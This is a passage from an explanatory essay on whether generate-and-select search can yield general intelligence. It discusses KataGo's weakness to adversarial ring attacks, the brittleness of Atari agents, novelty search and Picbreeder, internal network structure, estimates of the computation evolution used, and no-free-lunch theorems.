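| Repair | New adversary's win rate | Positions examined per move by the repaired program |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions (December 2023 version) | 65% | 4,096 |
| The same, with newer attacks added (May 2024 version) | 56% | 65,536 |
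| Nine rounds of training against new adversaries | 42% | 65,536 |
| A different type of network | 78% | 65,536 |

KataGo's developer had already tried the first repair, starting a fraction of a percent of self-play games from ring positions. This stopped the original adversary, but Tseng and colleagues found variants that still worked. They also found an unrelated attack in which KataGo gives away two stones and then can't recapture because a rule forbids repeating earlier positions. That attack won 91% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but it worked less well when KataGo searched further.

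In the second repair, KataGo trained until it could reliably beat the latest adversary. A new adversary then trained against the improved KataGo, and the process repeated. By the end, KataGo lost only a few percent of games to the attacks it had trained against. But another adversary, trained with less than 5% as much computation as KataGo, won 81% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move. It won only 4% when KataGo examined 4,096, so the repair had made attacks harder but not impossible. Human players see only slight differences between the ring attacks and can easily defend against all of them.

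The third repair tested whether the weakness came from KataGo's use of convolutions, which detect small local patterns and so might not recognise a large ring. The researchers trained a Go program with a transformer, a type of network that can compare distant parts of the board directly. It reached about the level of the best human players but had the same weakness.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself causes the weakness. A player that only meets copies of itself faces opponents with the same blind spots, so it may never lose a game because it has a bad way of judging whether a ring is safe. They do not rule out a more general problem with neural networks. They also found that defending against any fixed attack took little compute, so training on a much larger variety of attacks might eventually work.

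KataGo's own training switched to transformers in August 2026, in a run that has now produced more than 106 million games. The new networks are stronger and more efficient. But the project's training page lists no results against ring attacks, and the earlier transformer gives little reason to expect the switch alone to stop them.

Because KataGo won nearly every ordinary game, it had seemed able to tell which groups were safe, a skill amateurs learn. This is a small-scale example of premise 3.

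### Easier games, lower scores

In video games, a learned skill can break down without any opponent trained to exploit it. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) trained agents on Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. They then changed the layout but not the physics, and gave the agents no further training.

In a version of Breakout with the paddle moved up by a few pixels, an agent trained with A3C, a standard reinforcement learning method, averaged 0.6 points when it received only the screen image and 11.1 when it also received information about the objects on the screen. Schema Networks, a system that learns rules of cause and effect and uses them to plan, averaged 41.4. With a wall in the middle of the screen, the two A3C agents averaged 9.6 and 8.0 points, and Schema Networks averaged 35.2.

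This experiment is suggestive, but it has limitations. Kansky and colleagues do not report A3C's score on the standard game, so readers cannot tell how much of its skill it lost. A3C had also trained on only 200,000 frames, and the researchers were promoting an alternative to it.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) took agents with 200 million frames of training and tested them on Atari games changed in ways that mostly made them easier. In Freeway, for example, a chicken has to cross a busy road, and the altered version stops all the cars. About 130 people practised an original game for 10 to 15 minutes and then played both versions. Average human performance was higher on the altered version in 13 of the 15 games. Even IMPALA, the most robust of the standard agents, lost more than half its performance on 10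 of them.

The researchers chose those 15 changes partly because most agents did badly on them, so the figures do not describe a typical change. In a broader test on 17 games, IMPALA remained above expert human level on average. Agents that received a list of objects instead of raw pixels coped well with new colours but still had trouble when the gameplay changed.

Pong shows how such failures arise. The computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle with the ball, so an agent can work out where the ball is by watching the opponent. Agents learned to do this, and their scores fell when the researchers hid the opponent or made it stand still. Blüml and colleagues disagree with *Reward is enough* and conclude that reward alone does not produce agents that understand their task. Their evidence supports a narrower conclusion, because each agent had trained on a single version of its game. In that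 version of Pong, watching the opponent worked as well as following the ball.

### Training on many games

AutoML-Zero produced a program that could learn once it had a hundred tasks instead of one. DeepMind tried something similar with XLand, a simulated 3D environment in which a program generates both the landscapes and the multiplayer games that agents play. Because people did not have to design each task, agents could practise on an enormous variety.

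*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes several generations of agents. Each generation learned partly by imitating the best agent of the previous one, then improved further through reinforcement learning. The researchers wanted breadth, so they looked at how scores were spread across a set of test tasks, which meant an agent could not make up for failing at many games by excelling at a few. The final agents were competent at a wide range of games held back from training and failed completely on only a small percentage, which were also impossible for people.

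DeepMind's *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) tested how quickly an agent, called the Adaptive Agent, could learn something new. After training, the agent made repeated attempts at 30 unfamiliar, hand-written tasks, and human players tried the same tasks. Both improved with practice. On all but a few tasks, the agent's scores rose at least as steeply as the humans', especially over the first few attempts.

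Of all the game results, this result comes closest to what Chollet means by intelligence, because it measures progress on a new task. But Chollet would also take earlier practice into account, and the agent had trained extensively on tasks from the same simulated world. The 30 tests were new problems within that world, so they do not show that the agent could have learned chess, or even Breakout, at a human pace.

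More recently, researchers have looked for better ways to choose the varied situations an agent faces. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* describes a method called MAESTRO, which picks the environment and the opponent together because a setting that is easy against one opponent can be hard against another. A second method, MADRID, searches for situations in which a trained agent makes mistakes, without the computation needed to train an adversary like the one that beat KataGo. Newer versions of Chollet's ARC also use unfamiliar games to test language models.

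### What games imply for premises 1 and 4

AlphaZero was scored only on the results of its games, yet it discovered the 12 most popular human chess openings without seeing a human game. This is consistent with Premise 1, because good openings help to win games. In Pong, following the ball is a more general skill than following the opponent, but it earned the agents no higher score while both worked equally well. Varied training can reward the more general skill, as XLand suggests, but only if it includes cases where the narrower one fails. Ordinary self-play did not give KataGo enough of these cases.

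As for premise 4, a skill can be learnable even when the search space is huge. *Learning to Play* estimates that chess has about 10⁴⁷ possible positions. At 80 moves per game and 800 lines of play per move, AlphaZero's 44 million training games would have covered roughly 3 × 10¹² of them, a negligible share. That was enough to learn the game because weak players could learn from beating slightly weaker ones, and what the network learned in one position helped it in others.

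A defender of premise 4 can reply that there is no such step-by-step path to general intelligence. A chess game between two beginners produces a valid result, because the winner is determined by the rules however badly both sides played. When two poor reasoners disagree, there is usually no comparable set of rules for determining who is right. Mathematics and programming are partial exceptions, since a computer can check many of the answers.

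## Evolving toward a fixed target: mazes and pictures

A chess player that learns to beat slightly weaker players has usually moved closer to expert play. But on some problems, the steps that lead to the goal score worse than the steps that lead to a dead end. Researchers in evolutionary search call these problems deceptive.

The six-bit example becomes deceptive if the score is the number of 0s, except that 111111 scores 10. The best string is still 111111, but every flip toward it except the last lowers the score. From 110100 (score 3), the loop climbs to 000000 (score 6) and stays there, because any single flip would lower the score to 5. Selection drives the loop away from the answer, which is worse than the random guessing it did with the all-or-nothing score.

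*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) compares this to a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when people try to pull their fingers out. To escape, they first have to push them further in.

### A maze with a misleading score

Lehman and Stanley tested the problem on a simulated robot that had to get from a start to a finish in a fixed time. Six sensors measured the distance to nearby walls, and four showed the rough direction of the finish. A small neural network used these readings to steer. Evolution changed the network, which scored higher the closer the robot stopped to the finish. This distance was measured in a straight line, through any walls.

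In the harder of two mazes, several dead ends lead toward the finish. A robot that heads straight there gets stuck in one, close to the finish but on the wrong side of a wall. The real route passes through places with much lower scores. Suppose the dead end stops 20 units from the finish and an essential bend in the real route is 100 units away. A robot that has learned to reach the bend then scores 80 points less than one stuck in the dead end, so selection favours the stuck one.

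The alternative, novelty search, ignores the distance to the finish and rewards robots for doing something new. It scores a robot's behaviour, x, by its average distance from the k most similar behaviours seen so far:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

In the maze, the behaviour is the place where the robot stops, and dist is the squared distance between two stopping places. The nearest neighbours, μ₁ to μₖ, come from the current population and an archive of earlier robots that were unusually novel when they appeared. With k = 2, a robot that stops 1 and 3 units from its nearest neighbours scores (1 + 9) / 2 = 5. One that stops 10 and 20 units away scores (100 + 400) / 2 = 250, even if it is further from the finish.

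Both searches used NEAT, an evolutionary method that starts with very small networks and occasionally adds neurons and connections. A third version chose parents at random. Each had up to 250,000 trials per run:

| What selection favoured | Easier maze solved | Harder maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping near the finish | 40 of 40 runs | 3 of 40 runs |
| Stopping somewhere new | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
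| Nothing (random selection) | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

Even in the easier maze, searching for the finish took about three times as many trials as searching for novelty. In the harder one, searching for the finish did no better than random selection.

Novelty search is still a generate-and-select loop, though its score changes as the archive fills up. Because that score rewarded reaching new places, including the finish, novelty search does not contradict premise 1, that a loop improves only what its score rewards.

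The result also depended on what the researchers counted as new. When they described each robot only by its distance from the finish, robots in opposite corners could look identical, and novelty search solved the harder maze in just 11 of 40 runs. Novelty search still worked when they recorded positions roughly, by dividing the maze into 16 squares and noting only the square where each robot stopped, but it took about three times as many trials.

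### Breeding pictures

Picbreeder was a website where visitors evolved pictures by choosing the ones they liked. Each visitor saw 15 pictures and selected one or more as parents of the next 15. Visitors could publish a picture, and others could evolve it further. After seven years, the site had almost 10,000 evolved pictures from more than 1,000 users, according to Stanley in *The Picbreeder Experiment*.

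A small neural network generated each picture. It took a point's coordinates and distance from the centre, and calculated the point's brightness or colour. Running the network on every point produced the whole picture. NEAT made the random changes to the networks, as it did for the maze robots, but people did the selecting.

The site's best-known picture, a skull, emerged after 74 generations from ancestors that looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Nobody chose those ancestors for their resemblance to a skull. Woolley and Stanley (2011) report in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* that newcomers with no particular picture in mind often found an appealing one within 10 to 30 generations, while people who set out to breed a butterfly or a flower usually failed.

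### Rerunning evolution toward the same pictures

Woolley and Stanley then took six pictures from Picbreeder and tried to evolve them again, this time as explicit targets. They kept the same software and type of network but replaced the human visitors with a program that scored each candidate by how closely its brightness, and the changes in brightness between neighbouring points, matched those of the target. They ran the search 20 times for each picture, with 150 candidates per generation and up to 30,000 generations per run.

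| Target | Successful runs | Generations on Picbreeder | Average generations in successful reruns | Connections in the original network | Average connections in successful reruns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 14 of 20 | 1 | 3,774 | 5 | 23.4 |
| Crescent | 11 of 20 | 12 | 3,500 | 7 | 26.4 |
| Eye | 1 of 20 | 12 | 4,840 | 16 | 24 |
| Warp | 0 of 20 | 5 | – | 12 | – |
| Butterfly | 0 of 20 | 90 | – | 75 | – |
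| Skull | 0 of 20 | 74 | – | 57 | – |

Of the 120 runs, 94 failed. The original skull took 74 generations of 15 pictures, or about 1,100 pictures in all, while each failed rerun went through 4.5 million.

The failures don't seem to result from a poor method of comparing pictures. When the researchers gave the program the correct wiring for the simple pattern, so that evolution only had to tune five connections, 19 of 20 runs succeeded. They also argue that a more accurate comparison would make matters worse. The early ancestors of the eye picture looked nothing like an eye, so a program that measured resemblance more accurately would be even more likely to reject them. This argument applies to any score based on resemblance to the finished picture, but a score for something else, such as symmetry, might have kept those ancestors.

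However, Picbreeder's users never had to produce a skull. They produced thousands of pictures, and the researchers chose targets from among them. Woolley and Stanley acknowledge that even a person would find it virtually impossible to breed the skull again from scratch. The experiment therefore shows that finding some interesting picture is much easier than finding a particular one. General intelligence is a less exact target than a particular picture, because many different systems could qualify.

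### The case against ambitious objectives

Lehman and Stanley (2011) argue in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* that pursuing a fixed objective may limit what evolutionary search, and even machine learning as a whole, can achieve. The more ambitious the objective, they write, the less information the score gives about how to reach it. An ambitious objective usually requires many intermediate steps. Most of them don't resemble the objective, and nobody knows in advance which ones matter, so a search that scores candidates by their progress toward the objective can discard steps it needs.

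Suppose a loop starts with random programs and scores them on a reasoning exam. One program has developed crude memory, which could eventually support reasoning but earns no marks yet. Another always gives the most common answer and gets a few questions right. Selection keeps the second program and discards the first. Woolley and Stanley point out that natural evolution produced human-level intelligence even though that was not its objective.

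If this is right, premise 4 has a stronger basis, because an overall score can mislead the search as well as give it too little information. Testing the parts of reasoning separately, as premise 2 requires, might not help either, because someone would first have to know that crude memory was one of the parts. Lehman and Stanley do not dismiss trial-and-error search, but they think it should select for something other than progress toward the final goal. The AI researcher Jeff Clune has proposed generating AI through open-ended evolution of this kind.

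Novelty search also has problems. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the harder maze, it succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, and searching for the finish succeeded in 2. With the walls gone, a robot could stop somewhere new by wandering a little further across the empty ground outside, without learning anything about the maze. The space of possible programs is also vast, and most new behaviours have nothing to do with reasoning.

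Another reply is that scoring candidates on many tasks can remove the deception. If the maze robots had to reach finish points in many different places, a robot that could reach the bend in the real route would do well on those near the bend, and selection would favor it. Varied tasks had a similar effect in AutoML-Zero. But this works only if some of the tasks reward the intermediate steps.

People can also arrange tasks in order of difficulty, so that each prepares the system for the next. Lehman and Stanley object that such a curriculum requires detailed knowledge of the problem, and that the right steps toward an ambitious goal may be impossible to identify in advance. Their objection is less serious when experts know the subject well, as OpenAI's team did when it chose extra rewards for Dota 2. With self-play, people also don't have to design the whole curriculum by hand.

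### Two networks that draw the same skull

Training toward a fixed target can succeed. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) used gradients, which the evolutionary reruns lacked, to successfully train a network to draw the Picbreeder skull. They first had to rearrange the original wiring into regular layers, because gradient training failed otherwise.

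The new network drew a nearly identical skull, but its internal structure was very different. Each network calculates the image one point at a time, so a neuron's activity across all the points can be displayed as a picture. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the gradient-trained network, the neurons' pictures show irregular patches, and the two sides become symmetrical only in the final output.

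Kumar and colleagues then changed one connection at a time. In the Picbreeder network, changing one connection opened and closed the mouth, and changing another made an eye wink. In the gradient-trained network, such changes only distorted the skull.

They call the gradient-trained network's structure a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means the network handles one idea, such as symmetry, through several unconnected mechanisms. "Entangled" means features that should be independent affect one another, as if changing a person's hair colour in a picture also changed the trees behind them. The opposite is a unified factored representation, in which each regularity appears once and independent features stay separate.

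Kumar and colleagues also examined combinations of neurons in the gradient-trained network and changed many connections at once, and the disorder remained. These tests address the possible objection that the network has an orderly structure that is hard to see in single neurons. The researchers found similar results for two other pictures and with a more standard type of neuron.

The skull is an unusually clear example of premise 3, that a system can pass the tests but lack the capacity. The gradient-trained network outputs the right value for every point in the picture, so no test of its output could reveal the difference, which appears only when someone tries to change the picture.

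But the network trained on a single picture, so treating the two sides separately did not increase its error, much as in AutoML-Zero's one-task search. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a network trained on a huge number of skulls might discover symmetry, but they did not test this.

They expect evolution toward a single fixed objective to produce the same disorder as gradient descent. The oversized networks in Woolley and Stanley's successful reruns are some evidence for this. The Picbreeder skull, by contrast, inherited its symmetry from ancestors that had acquired it by generation 36, long before any of them looked like a skull.

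### Later experiments and large models

Two studies from November 2026 tested whether internal structure affects learning. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, retrained networks on one part of a picture and measured the damage to the rest. In one test, they trained each network to open and then close the skull's mouth 30 times, using only the area around the mouth. The Picbreeder network kept the face intact, while the gradient-trained one gradually corrupted it. The same pattern appeared in three other tests on Picbreeder images.

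The advantage disappeared when the researchers painted an arbitrary X on one side of the skull, a change that did not fit the network's structure. The original tests also favoured Picbreeder, because their targets came from altering its own networks. As a check, the researchers used an image-editing model to create new targets with a smaller nose and a different open mouth. The Picbreeder network again preserved the skull better in the long run, although its early changes were large. Not every new target worked equally well.

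Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, looked for a way to get more orderly structure from gradient training. They added a second network that compresses the first network's internal activity into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct it. Regular patterns are easier to reconstruct, so training minimises two errors at once:

$$\text{total error} = \text{task error} + \lambda \times \text{reconstruction error}$$

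Here λ sets how much the second error counts. With this addition, some networks that learned to draw a Picbreeder butterfly developed much more symmetrical internal patterns, though results varied between runs.

The researchers also trained a small transformer on half of the 9,312 possible problems in a type of division that uses only the numbers from 0 to 96. Such a network usually memorises its training problems long before it can solve new ones. The typical run took 98,000 training steps to reach 99% accuracy on the other half without the new method, and 8,000 with the best version of it. These counts leave out the extra computation for the second network. In some versions, even an untrained second network made learning two or three times faster, so part of the benefit may come from the pressure to compress alone.

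These results weaken the idea that good internal structure requires open-ended search, since the networks still trained toward a fixed target. But both studies used small networks, and the evidence from large language models is indirect. Kumar and colleagues found that GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese, which suggests it did not have one general method of counting. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. It may have learned a general method, or enough separate ones to cover the common cases.

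Evidence from newer models is mixed too. Sheppard and colleagues point to studies that found orderly internal patterns for colours and days of the week. They also cite an experiment in which GPT-5 became 18.3% worse at following instructions after changes to the prompt that did not affect its meaning. They suggest models may develop unified structure for topics with plenty of training data and fractured structure for topics with little. If so, the problem would be most serious on unfamiliar tasks, which are central to Chollet's definition of intelligence.

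## What natural selection and mathematical proofs say about search

Natural selection is the only process known to have produced general intelligence, and it works by trial and error. Organisms vary at random, and the genes of those that leave the most offspring become more common. This is consistent with the argument for a limit, which is only that people cannot run enough trials. Evolution's success therefore bears mainly on premise 4, and its value as evidence depends on how much luck was involved and how much computing it would take to do something similar. Some researchers have also turned to mathematics, where two theorems seem to set limits on any search or learning method.

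### The argument from evolution

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argues that because evolution produced human-level intelligence, people can probably build human-level AI before long, meaning within centuries. His reasoning is that people have foresight, which evolution lacked, so they should be able to get the same result much faster.

A critic might object that evolution needed an enormous amount of luck, or a history too complex to duplicate. Chalmers responded by rewording the argument's first premise to say that evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously". Anyone who suspects extraordinary luck must then reject that premise, which Chalmers still found plausible. But he also warned that every route to AI had proved surprisingly difficult, and thought the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms rather than building faster hardware.

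Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two versions of the argument from evolution. In the first, evolution's success shows that producing intelligence is not extremely hard, so engineers will probably manage it by some method. In the second, engineers will manage it by running evolutionary search on computers fast enough to match what natural selection did. Only the second directly supports trial-and-error search, since the first would also hold if people wrote the program by hand. Both assume that intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve.

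### Would evolution usually succeed?

Evolution's success on Earth may not show how easily evolution produces intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom describe two possibilities. Perhaps a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level intelligence, and most planets with life produce it. Or perhaps there is no such path, and only 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life ever does. In both cases, everyone who asks how likely intelligence is to evolve lives on a planet where it did. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect.

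How much it weakens the argument depends on an unsettled question about probability, which Shulman and Bostrom illustrate with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. One of these people, who knows the setup, learns that their room number is between 1 and 10 and has to judge how likely it is that the coin landed heads.

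Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were a random sample of all observers of their kind. After heads, everyone has a room number that low, but after tails only 1 person in 100 does. Heads is therefore 100 times as likely as tails, so it has a probability of 100/101. The self-indication assumption adds that a person's own existence is evidence for hypotheses on which many people exist. Before the person learns the room number, this makes tails 100 times as likely as heads. The two factors cancel, and the probability of heads is one half.

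Adding the self-indication assumption makes the smooth evolutionary path about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as the improbable accident, because the smooth path leads to that many times more planets with observers like us. This would rescue the argument, but the same reasoning requires anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like themselves to become certain that it exists. With the self-sampling assumption alone, the fact that humans evolved favours neither the smooth path nor the accident.

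The selection effect guarantees only that intelligence evolved among our own ancestors, so it does not bias the evidence from other species. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses nevertheless evolved memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows and elephants, whose ancestors separated from ours more recently, also evolved impressive intelligence.

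This suggests that getting from a worm to an animal that can learn and use tools does not take extraordinary luck. The steps before and after are less certain. Nervous systems evolved only once, according to Shulman and Bostrom, so luck may have played a large part in that step. No other living species has reached human-level intelligence, although humans may have prevented that by becoming the dominant tool users. Octopus brains might also work in a way that evolution could not easily extend to human-level reasoning, just as programmers cannot easily adapt a chess program to other tasks.

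Shulman and Bostrom conclude that, without the self-indication assumption, the evidence is consistent with intelligence being exceedingly hard to evolve. But the evidence rules out many particular ways it could have been hard, so they think evolution should still raise our confidence that human-level AI is feasible.

### How much computation evolution used

Even if evolution was not especially lucky, it ran for a very long time on a very large population. Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computation it would take to simulate that process. They counted neurons rather than animals, because evaluating a candidate would probably require simulating its brain as it develops and learns.

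There are about 10¹⁹ insects in the world. Giving each one the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, which is generous, makes 10²⁴ neurons, and Shulman and Bostrom multiplied this by ten to cover all other animals. They assumed that evolution worked with this many neurons for a billion years, or about 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds. The total then depends on how much detail the simulation needs:

| Model of a neuron | Operations per neuron per second | Total operations |
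|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons simulated together | 1 to 10 | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁴² |
| Very simple neuron | 1,000 | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
| Neuron with realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 4 × 10⁴⁷ |
| Neuron divided into many compartments | 1.2 to 12 billion | 4 × 10⁵⁰ to 4 × 10⁵¹ |

Shulman and Bostrom estimate that a computer would need to perform 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second to finish in one year. The low end seems to be an error, since their own inputs give about 10³⁴.

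Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* contains a better-known estimate. "TAI" stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra assumed about 10²¹ animals alive at a time, mostly as simple as tiny worms, with nervous systems that perform 10⁴ operations per second on average. Over roughly 10¹⁶ seconds, this comes to

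$$10^{21} \times 10^{4} \times 10^{16} = 10^{41} \text{ operations.}$$

This is close to the lowest figure in the table. Cotra used it as one of several possible guides to how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, and it was the highest of them.

AI training runs use far less computation. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, a language model that xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Companies rarely publish figures for their newest models, but the available hardware roughly limits how large a run can be. A million AI chips, each performing 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, would perform about 3 × 10²⁸ operations in a year. That would be an enormous run even in 2026, and matching Cotra's figure would take about 3 trillion runs of that size.

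Premise 4 is therefore right about a literal rerun of evolution. But engineers could skip parts of the process. Much of natural selection acted on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as immune systems that had to keep up with parasites, and mutations that had always been fatal kept recurring. To bring Cotra's 10⁴¹ down to 3 × 10²⁸, engineers would have to save between 12 and 13 orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Shulman and Bostrom say the savings could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude for all anyone knows, so Cotra's estimate cannot settle whether an improved version would be feasible.

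The estimates also leave out the computation needed to simulate the animals' bodies and surroundings. Simulating a world as detailed as the real one would take an infeasible amount of computation, but Shulman and Bostrom think the evolution of general intelligence is unlikely to require that much detail. They think an artificial environment designed to favour abstract reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature, which also favours fast instincts and sharp eyesight.

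### Evolution had one score

Natural selection had a single score, reproductive success, with no separate tests for memory, planning or language. These abilities spread when they helped animals survive and breed. They could also disappear when a larger brain's need for food and slow development reduced the number of offspring by more than the abilities increased it.

This is strong evidence against premise 2, at least as a claim about what is possible. A loop that scores one thing can produce a capacity that it doesn't score directly. Evolution also shows why one overall score need not be all-or-nothing. An animal with a slightly better memory might find slightly more food and raise slightly more young, so selection could reward small improvements long before any animal could reason. However, the maze experiments showed that following a score can also lead a search away from the steps that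 matter.

Premise 2 applies again, in a weaker form, when engineers try to reproduce evolution's results with less computation. One shortcut that Shulman and Bostrom suggest is a smooth series of increasingly difficult intelligence tests, but Lehman and Stanley's objection to curricula could apply to it. The less an engineer knows about which early abilities matter, the more the search must rely on an indirect score, as evolution does, and the more trials it is likely to need.

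*Reward is enough*, the 2021 article by Silver and colleagues, generalises from cases like this. In one of its examples, a squirrel that tries to get as much food as possible has to recognise nuts, climb trees, remember where it buried its supplies and keep other squirrels from stealing them. Silver and colleagues treat reproductive success as one possible reward and point out that engineers can choose others.

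The hypothesis in "Reward Is Enough" is weaker on premise 4, because the paper offers no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need. Someone could accept that reward is enough in principle and still think that the necessary training is impractical.

Peter Vamplew and colleagues raised a different objection in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022). They argue that a single numerical reward cannot account for some aspects of intelligence, because people and animals pursue several goals at once, and that training a powerful system on one could make it unsafe. Silver and colleagues had already written that a single reward can represent a weighted combination of goals. This answers part of the objection, but someone still has to choose the weights, and an agent trained with one set may behave badly when priorities change.

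Animals suggest how both sides could be partly right. Evolution selected for a single score, reproductive success, but it produced brains that learn within a lifetime from many signals, such as hunger, pain, fear and curiosity, rather than by calculating an expected number of descendants.

### Learning within a lifetime

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, bases an objection on the difference between what evolution does and what an animal learns during its life. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), he argues that the genome corresponds to the code of a learning algorithm, and that training a model corresponds to the learning one person does in a lifetime. On this view, evolution filled the role of the programmer by producing a brain that learns well, and the brain then acquired most of its competence from experience.

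The size of the genome makes this plausible. It has about 3 billion letters of DNA, each worth 2 bits, for a total of about 750 megabytes. A human brain has something like 100 trillion connections, so the genome cannot list each one. Natural selection also never favored people for writing software or proving theorems, and those who can do these things learned them.

If Byrnes is right, 10⁴¹ operations is the amount of computation evolution used to find the learning algorithm, not the amount needed to train a general intelligence. People might find such an algorithm by thinking about the problem instead. Cotra also estimated the computation involved in one person's learning. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second would perform 10²⁴ in about 32 years, or 1/500 of Epoch AI's estimate for training Grok 4. The largest training runs would then already use more computation than a human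 learner needs, and what they lack would be a better algorithm.

This makes general intelligence look more attainable, but it also weakens evolution as evidence for trial-and-error search. If people write the learning algorithm themselves, they can skip evolution's very long search for one. People also learn by imitating others, following instructions and predicting what will happen, and these are not obviously generate-and-select loops. But a newborn foal can walk within hours, so genes can supply more than a general ability to learn, though how much they supply in humans is disputed.

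Jeff Clune takes nearly the opposite view of what engineers should do, arguing in *AI-GAs: AI-generating algorithms* (2019) that they should automate the search for the learning algorithm as well. Clune says most AI researchers try to discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time, hoping that someone will later combine them. They may never find all the pieces, and combining hundreds of them could be extremely difficult. This resembles the difficulty in premises 2 and 3.

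In Clune's alternative, an outer loop searches for systems that learn well. This requires progress in using computers to search for network architectures, learning algorithms, and the environments in which the systems learn. Clune supports the approach with the history of machine learning, in which learned solutions have repeatedly replaced hand-designed ones, and with evolution on Earth, which shows that a simple outer process can produce general intelligence. AutoML-Zero's rediscovery of backpropagation is a small example of a computer search for learning algorithms.

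The obvious problem is the amount of computation required. The outer loop has to measure how well each candidate learns, so a single trial can include a whole training run. Clune expects engineers to find shortcuts that evolution lacked, but nobody knows whether they would save enough. Byrnes's approach avoids most of this computation and depends on human insight instead.

### No free lunch

Some arguments for a limit rely on mathematical proofs instead of estimates of this kind. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997), David Wolpert and William Macready proved that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey of proofs about what AI cannot do, lists this theorem and a similar one for learning from labeled examples.

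The theorem covers a finite set of candidates, a finite set of possible scores, and methods that never test the same candidate twice. For any two such methods, a₁ and a₂,

$$\sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a_2)$$

Here f is one way of assigning scores to all the candidates, and dₘ is the series of scores that a method obtains in its first m trials. P is the probability of obtaining that series. The sum covers every possible f and gives each the same weight.

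For example, suppose three candidates, A, B and C, stand in a row and each scores 0 or 1, so there are eight ways to assign the scores. A search method called Climber tests A first. If A scores 1, Climber next tests its neighbour, B. Otherwise it tests C. A second method, Contrarian, also starts with A, but then tests C if A scores 1 and B if A scores 0. The table shows how many points each method finds in two trials.

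| Scores of A, B, C | Climber | Contrarian |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **8** | **8** |

Climber's strategy gains nothing overall, even though it seems more sensible, because its losses on 0, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 1 exactly cancel its gains on 0, 0, 1 and 1, 1, 0.

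Now suppose neighbouring candidates tend to have similar scores, so the two zigzag patterns, 0, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 1, never occur. Across the remaining six patterns, Climber finds 7 points and Contrarian finds 5, so even this small amount of structure makes Climber the better method.

Larger search spaces have far more possible scoring patterns without useful structure. The strings of six bits in the first section could score anything from 0 to 6, and there are 7⁶⁴, or about 10⁵⁴, ways to assign those scores to the 64 strings. Almost all of these look like random noise, so finding a good string doesn't help find a better one. Counting the 1s is a rare exception, which is why loops work on it.

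Real problems are also exceptions. Changing one pixel rarely turns a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, and a slightly better chess player usually wins slightly more games. Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that no model is necessarily better than another on an arbitrary problem, but a good model exists for any particular function that a computer can calculate. Convolutional networks, for example, learn easily from photographs because their design gives them a built-in tendency, called an inductive bias, that suits the structure of natural images.

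The no-free-lunch theorem is little guide to whether a trial-and-error loop could produce general intelligence in this world, because if it ruled that out, it would rule out natural selection too. It does show that, across all conceivable tasks, a system that does better on some must do worse on others. Legg and Hutter's formula avoids this problem by giving simple environments more weight, so an agent can score highly by being good at finding simple patterns.

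The theorem has exceptions even within pure mathematics. *Impossibility Results in AI* also lists "free lunch" results for continuous spaces and for coevolution, in which candidates compete with one another, as in self-play. In those settings, some methods can outperform others on average.

### A proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, make a stronger claim. They say they have proved that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable. A problem is intractable in this sense if the resources needed to solve it grow explosively as the problem gets larger. A method that takes n² steps needs 10,000 of them when n is 100, but one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰.

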